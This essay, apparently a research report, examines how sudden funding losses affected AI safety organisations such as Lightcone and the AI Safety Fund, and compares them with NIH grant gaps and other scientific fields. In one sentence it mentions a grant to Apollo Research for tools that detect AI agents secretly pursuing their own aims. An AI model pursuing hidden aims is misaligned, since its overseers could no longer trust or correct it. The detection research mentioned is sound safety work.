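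OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would let the institute fund more of the projects it had already vetted, without creating a new programme or influencing the selection. OpenAI argued that AI companies are well placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in much theoretical and exploratory work. It also wanted outsiders to study ideas that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. A company is poorly placed to choose such projects because its staff may favour research that resembles their own.

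The arrangement also gives researchers some protection if OpenAI changes its priorities again. After the Superalignment team broke up, no other organisation was ready to run another round of the Fast Grants. If OpenAI stopped paying into the Alignment Project, the institute would still have its reviewers, its records of good unfunded proposals and more than a dozen other backers. But Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are among those backers, and a downturn in the AI industry could lead several of them to cut their contributions at once.

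Independent administration does not remove every conflict of interest. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted at the launch that Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, was on the project's advisory board. He was already an adviser seven months before OpenAI announced its contribution, so his seat was not a condition of the money. Yoshua Bengio, another adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first 60 grants. The institute's published account of the selection does not explain how it handled this conflict.

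Researchers who rely on such a fund also depend on the organisation that runs it. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August, applications were closed, and the UK AI Security Institute had written on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" (*The Alignment Project*), though it still expected to offer other academic grants.

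The institute did not explain the change there, but it was losing some of the staff who had run the first round. Irving and several colleagues from its alignment team announced in 2026 that they were founding a non-profit, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment group. Their departure may have left too few staff to review another 800 applications, although their announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, does not discuss the second round. The Fast Grants had also lost their organisers within months, and a fund with many backers can be vulnerable to the same problem.

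Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It may eventually make grants to others, but it does not plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that recruiting experienced people could unintentionally reduce opportunities for those starting out. OpenAI had told newcomers in 2023 that there had "never been a better time" to begin.

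## What happened after other sudden funding losses, in AI safety and in other sciences?

On 14 June 2024, Good Ventures, AI safety's largest donor, stopped supporting "a handful of sub-causes", although it still had plenty of money and planned to keep increasing its giving. Berger (2024), chief executive of Open Philanthropy, most of whose grants Good Ventures funds, reported the decision in *An update from Good Ventures*. Good Ventures put the sub-causes at less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one area. It had taken on new subjects faster than its leaders could get to know them, and now wanted to concentrate on fewer. It apologised to the grantees and told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

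Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's co-founder, gave critics a fuller explanation. He said unusual grants used up his attention, energy and political influence as well as his money, because the public held him responsible for them even if someone else had chosen them. For example, people in San Francisco associated him with a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported the man. Moskovitz had once suggested giving money to an independent regrantor to avoid this problem, but his team persuaded him that critics would still blame him.

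Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before it told the public, so they had more warning than FTX's grantees. But it did not publish a full list of the areas it was leaving, and neither did Open Philanthropy. Readers asked for one because other donors could not easily fill gaps they did not know about.

Wild animal welfare was one of these areas, and it shows that a replacement funder is likely to help the previous funder's existing grantees. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half the budget of the Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, made a non-binding commitment to support it through 2026, along with the other regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer fund. The commitment did not cover wild animal research at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, because Open Philanthropy had not been funding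 that work. An organisation that had hoped to apply for its first grant therefore lost that chance and got no replacement.

### Research on AI sentience

Good Ventures also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. This subject is related to AI safety, which is mainly about harm that AI might cause. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it as a new area, so researchers lost expected funding more than existing grants. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from Rethink Priorities estimated that the think tank had lost significant funding for the subject, but called the estimate speculative. The think tank had raised some money elsewhere, with no long-term commitments.

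Moskovitz worried that this research would lead people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on their makers, as in the *Terminator* films. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that people trying to control AI minds ought to ask whether those minds have moral value. Moskovitz did not dispute that the question mattered, and he hoped another donor would fund the work and defend it publicly.

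Other donors did so within a year. On 28 May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures announced a Digital Sentience Consortium in *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities*. Longview, which advises large donors, hosted it. The three funders offered research fellowships, career transition fellowships and grants for applied projects. The research fellowships covered one or two years' salary, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes this as the first large-scale funding call specifically for the subject.

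AI companies were hiring too. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic employed Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare and hired Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about the moral status of AI. Carlsmith had worked at Open Philanthropy, though it is unclear whether Good Ventures' decision influenced his move.

On 1 October 2025, less than 16 months after the original announcement, Berger reported that Good Ventures was again willing to consider funding research on AI sentience. He thought this changed little in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors. Longview held another funding round in 2026, with applications due by 24 July (*New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*).

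The subject therefore grew after its most obvious funder declined to support it. It might have grown faster with Good Ventures' money, and rising public interest in AI probably helped. The new funding was also less settled than the number of donors suggests. The Navigation Fund, one of the three original backers, soon transferred its work on the subject to the Astera Institute. Someone who needed a salary in June 2024 would have waited more than 11 months before they could even apply to the consortium.

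### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, lost Open Philanthropy's support in stages. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* records two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. An exit grant gives an organisation time to find another donor or close a project. Lightcone's came before Good Ventures' public announcement.

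After the announcement, Good Ventures would no longer accept any recommendations to fund Lightcone Infrastructure. According to Lightcone, the rule covered almost any organisation that helped build the rationality community (people interested in better reasoning who gather around LessWrong), even if this was a small part of its work. Lightcone thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still considered LessWrong worth funding. This is a grantee's account of its own merits, but Eli Rose, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker who had worked on some of Lightcone's grants, also said publicly that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field.

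Lightcone had already lost another major funder in FTX's collapse. Its annual spending fell from about $8 million to $3 million during 2023, so Good Ventures' 2024 decision cannot explain that cut. Lightcone roughly estimated that by late 2024 it had lost two-thirds of its 2022 funding sources, and that another sixth was going towards its debt from the FTX settlement. In November 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank, enough for about 24 days at the $3 million it expected to spend over the next year.

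Individual donors kept Lightcone open. The cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb had each given $1 million in 2023, and the writer Scott Alexander gave $100,000. In 2025, donations almost exactly matched Lightcone's net spending of $3.1 million. About $1 million of that spending was mortgage interest that Lightcone had put off paying in 2024, which had helped it survive that year.

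Lightcone's main work continued. LessWrong had almost twice as many users in 2025 as the year before, and Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of powerful AI. However, Lightcone expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Its donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, shows $1,457,155, though it may have raised more through other channels.

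The loss did more damage to Lightcone's work for other funders. Lightcone had helped build a system through which the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others distributed more than $100 million in five years. It also ran Lightspeed Grants, designed to help new donors fund the field. Habryka said he largely stopped developing Lightspeed because Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything at Lightcone except LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's earlier cut had weakened a project meant to reduce the field's dependence on one donor, which Berger had described as a structural risk.

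### The AI Safety Fund

A funding programme can also lose the organisation that runs it while its donors are still willing to pay. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million for independent research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and several foundations and Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit, managed the fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* described Meridian's management as independent, which mattered because some of the money was for outside tests of the companies' own models.

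Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was winding down, although the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding environment for US non-profits. Its board chair said public policy shifts had worsened its already difficult finances. Meridian's problems therefore began outside AI safety, but its closure left an AI safety fund without a manager.

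The Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund itself. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, which the Forum chose from more than 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000. Apollo Research received a grant for tools to detect AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and SecureBio received one for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

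The last call for proposals had closed in January 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the grantees is dated 11 December. Meridian's closure may have contributed to that delay of almost 11 months. But the Forum announced the grants only after paying at least part of the money, so some grantees may have been working for much of that time.

The Frontier Model Forum then restricted the fund's remaining money to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent obstacles to AI safety and security. Researchers with broad or exploratory proposals would probably have to look elsewhere. The Forum may have made the change partly because little money was left. The 11 grants alone had used up to half of the fund's total of just over $10 million, and the fund had also paid an earlier group.

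The takeover rescued the programme, but it also removed the independent manager between the companies and the researchers. An association of AI companies now decides who gets money to find faults in those companies' products. Researchers might avoid proposing work that would embarrass a member, even if the Forum never rejected a project for that reason.

### What a late grant does to laboratory staff

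Funding losses in AI safety have affected too few people, and coincided with too many other changes, for anyone to isolate the effect of the lost money. Biomedical research offers much better evidence. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used US tax and census records to follow staff at laboratories whose grants arrived late.

They studied the R01, the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late, for example because Congress has not passed a budget. About a fifth of the renewed grants that expired between 2005 and 2018 had a funding gap of more than 30 days, and half of these gaps lasted more than 88 days.

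Tham and colleagues included only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, so everyone in the study worked on a project that reviewers had judged worth continuing. The main sample covered about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that had a single R01 grant. Another 13,500 people worked in 1,200 laboratories with more than one.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much outcomes changed in the two groups. For example, if the share of staff without a US job rose from 2% to 10% in laboratories with continuous funding and from 2% to 13% in those with a gap, the increases would be 8 and 11 percentage points. The researchers would attribute the extra 3 points to the gap, assuming that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

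Three percentage points was also the actual result for laboratories with one R01, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. It varied widely between groups:

| Group | Effect of a funding gap |
|---|---|
| All staff, one R01 | 3 percentage points more likely to have no US job |
| Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, one R01 | 6.1 percentage points more likely |
| Faculty, one R01 | No detectable effect on employment |
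| Staff with more than one R01 in the laboratory | No detectable effect on employment or earnings |

Most people stayed in work. The estimate implies that one extra trainee left US employment for every eight laboratories with a funding gap, assuming about two students or postdoctoral researchers per laboratory. But the trainees who left usually did not return to science. About 70% of the extra trainees who left were missing from the 2020 census, which suggests they had moved abroad, and 96% published less than before. Faculty who left kept publishing at a similar rate.

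Among people who stayed in the US workforce, those from laboratories with one R01 earned 20% less after a funding gap than people with continuous funding. This estimate is less certain than the employment result because it covers only people who had a US job every year afterwards, and the gap affected who did. Still, it is evidence against the idea that most of them left for better-paid work in industry.

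Delays might have been more common in weaker laboratories, whose staff would have left anyway. The chance of a gap did rise by 12 percentage points each time a scientist had to resubmit an application, but the main results held up after Tham and colleagues adjusted for resubmissions. The affected laboratories with one R01 had also been publishing more than the others, about 12 papers a year compared with nine. And if delays were only a sign of weak laboratories, staff in laboratories with several R01s should have suffered too.

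The most likely explanation is that laboratories had little to cut except salaries. One year before its grant expired, the typical laboratory with one R01 spent $13,900 a month on staff and $900 on suppliers. Scientists told the study's researchers that universities sometimes provided bridge funding, but rarely enough to keep everyone. A laboratory with another grant could move salaries onto it until the first was renewed.

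Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more measurable harm than gaps of 30 to 90 days. This makes sense if uncertainty drives people away, because staff in the first month of a gap already do not know when or whether the money will come. One scientist described a technician who had found another job by the time the grant arrived. Another scientist's university had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure, so some may have left even when no gap occurred.

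Open Philanthropy aimed to answer non-urgent applications from FTX's grantees within six weeks, which is fast for a large funder but longer than the 30 days that mattered in the NIH laboratories. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge student who lost his FTX grant, left after 82 days, slightly less than the median gap in the NIH study. The NIH laboratories eventually got their money, so these estimates of how many people leave are probably too low for a permanent loss.

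### Fields that lose funding or a leader

The NIH study tracks individual researchers, but a field can recover even if some of its researchers leave. Stem cell research is an example. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. American scientists could keep their other federal grants, so the policy restricted funding for one subject but did not end federal support for the people who studied it.

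*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used publication and citation records to estimate how much research US scientists would have produced without the restriction, again by comparing changes between groups. Actual US output fell 35% to 40% short of that estimate. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. It then narrowed, mainly because of researchers at elite American institutions and those with foreign collaborators.

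The total number of papers therefore did not reflect a change in who could do the research. Scientists at leading universities had better access to private donors and foreign laboratories than those at small state universities. In AI safety, too, a research direction could produce more papers each year while students and newcomers drop out of it.

Scientists who lose money for one subject could instead switch to another. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers used scientists' responses to NIH calls for applications on particular subjects to estimate how much money it took to draw them away from their usual work. Even a small change of subject required a substantial amount. A new subject may require different equipment, contacts and background knowledge, and a scientist's existing reputation may count for less there.

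When specialists would find it hard to switch to another research direction, they have a strong reason to look for another funder, which helps their field survive a short interruption. The same difficulty makes the field harder to rebuild after they leave. A new grant programme has to persuade people to give up work they are already good at, which usually costs more than keeping the original specialists.

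The sudden loss of a leading scientist can also reduce the output of the researchers who worked with them. *Superstar Extinction* (Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 leading academics who died unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Deaths are useful to study here because, unlike resignations, they are rarely a response to how well the research is going.

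When a leading scientist dies, the field may do better than the scientist's colleagues. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Former collaborators published less in these fields afterwards, but outsiders published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leader while he or she was alive.

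A leader who resigns may keep working in the field, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. A researcher who left AI safety altogether would be a closer parallel to these deaths.

### The US grant terminations of 2025

In 2025 the US government cancelled large numbers of research grants. Michael Liu and colleagues counted the early losses at the NIH in *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations at the National Institutes of Health* (2025). Between late February and early April, the agency terminated 694 grants worth about $1.8 billion. Around 30% of that money was still unspent, so the immediate loss was closer to $540 million.

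Funding cuts can affect many people even when they hit a small share of research. In *Clinical Trials Affected by Research Grant Terminations at the National Institutes of Health* (2025), Vishal Patel and colleagues found that 383 trials had lost funding by mid-August, about one in 30 of those they examined. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the affected trials. Unlike a proof, which a theorist can put aside for six months, a trial that stops giving patients a drug may have to start again.

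These counts measure how much research lost its grants, not how many scientists left or changed subject. Courts also ordered the NIH to restore some of the grants. The study of late R01s is a rough guide to what may follow, but its estimates are probably too low for this case. In that study, a fifth of laboratories had a gap in funding while most still had money. One scientist said that good people who left were "picked up by other labs". When an agency cancels many grants in a few weeks, other laboratories are less able to hire, and a laboratory may also lose a second grant from the same agency.

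The Meridian Institute's closure shows that government grant cuts can also harm researchers who didn't lose grants themselves. An AI safety project that had never received federal money could still depend on an organisation hurt by changes in federal policy.

### Which factors predict the outcome?

Five factors help predict whether people and research survive a sudden loss of funding. The evidence for the first three comes mainly from the NIH study of late grants.

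| Factor | Evidence | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A second source of money | Staff with several R01s in their laboratory had no detectable job losses | The same people keep working on the project |
| Seniority | Faculty kept their jobs, while trainees were hit about twice as hard as staff in general | Students and newcomers leave first |
| Length of the gap | Gaps over 90 days did no more measurable harm than gaps of 30 to 90 days | Help needs to arrive within weeks |
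| Cost of switching subject | Scientists needed a lot of money to make even small changes | Specialists look for a new funder, while generalists change subject |
| Loss of a leader | Collaborators published less and outsiders published more | The group shrinks, but others may take up the question |

A second source of money is the best-supported predictor. It also fits AI safety, where AI Impacts could absorb an unpaid FTX grant because it had other donors. But in the NIH study, the second grant often came from the same agency as the first. Such a grant protects a laboratory when one payment is late, but not when the funder collapses or leaves the field. Lightcone had three large funders in 2022, and two of them stopped supporting it within about two years. It had more protection than an organisation with one donor, but much less than three independent funders would have given it.

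Seniority matters partly because, as with FTX's grantees, it usually comes with another source of income. A student with a guaranteed stipend should therefore be safer than an experienced independent researcher who lives from one grant to the next. AI safety has many such researchers, so seniority may predict who is safe less reliably there than in biology.

The effect was no stronger after 90 days, which means that much of the damage happens early. A small emergency grant in the first month may therefore keep more people in a field than a larger programme that opens half a year later. The study covered only laboratories that eventually got their grants back, so a permanent loss could still be worse than a month's delay.

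The difficulty of switching topics and the project's leadership affect whether a line of research continues more than they affect whether individual researchers find work. Outsiders could easily take up weak-to-strong generalization, but a project that depended on one company's unpublished code would have been much harder to continue, even if its leader found a better job.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

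The largest difference is that AI companies hire so many AI safety researchers. Biologists who left a laboratory after a funding gap usually earned less than colleagues who stayed, but an AI safety researcher who loses a grant may earn more. At the Long-Term Future Fund, for example, Habryka had aimed to pay about 30% below industry, so a grantee paid at that rate would have earned about 43% more in an industry job.

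This makes a funding loss less likely to end a researcher's career, but it can make the original research more likely to stop. Someone studying alignment theory might take a job improving a commercial model and never return to the theory. People in the NIH study who lost their jobs and stopped publishing had probably left research, whereas an AI safety researcher who did the same could still have an excellent research job working on a different question.

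Publications are also a less reliable sign of continued research in AI safety than in biology. University biologists have strong reasons to publish, whereas a company may keep useful safety research private. A researcher who moves from a grant to a company could stop publishing but keep working, so treating the lack of papers as a stall would exaggerate the damage. Counting papers can also understate a loss if a company publishes the work that helps its products and ends the rest.

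Demand for AI researchers does not protect everyone. Companies compete for people who can train models or run large experiments, but have less use for a first-year student or a philosopher without technical experience. These newcomers are closer to the trainees in the NIH study. Philosophers can find jobs at AI companies, as Joe Carlsmith did at Anthropic, but he already had an established reputation.

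Biomedical funding gaps are also a poor guide to what happens when researchers lose computing power. A typical laboratory with one R01 grant spent more than 90% of its budget on people, so money for salaries could keep most of its work going. It would have done little to help the Superalignment researchers, who had salaries but not enough computing power.

The AI industry also supplies jobs and grant money. While it is growing, a researcher who loses a grant has a good chance of finding a job or another donor. A downturn could take away both at once, along with future donations from Anthropic employees whose shares had lost their value.
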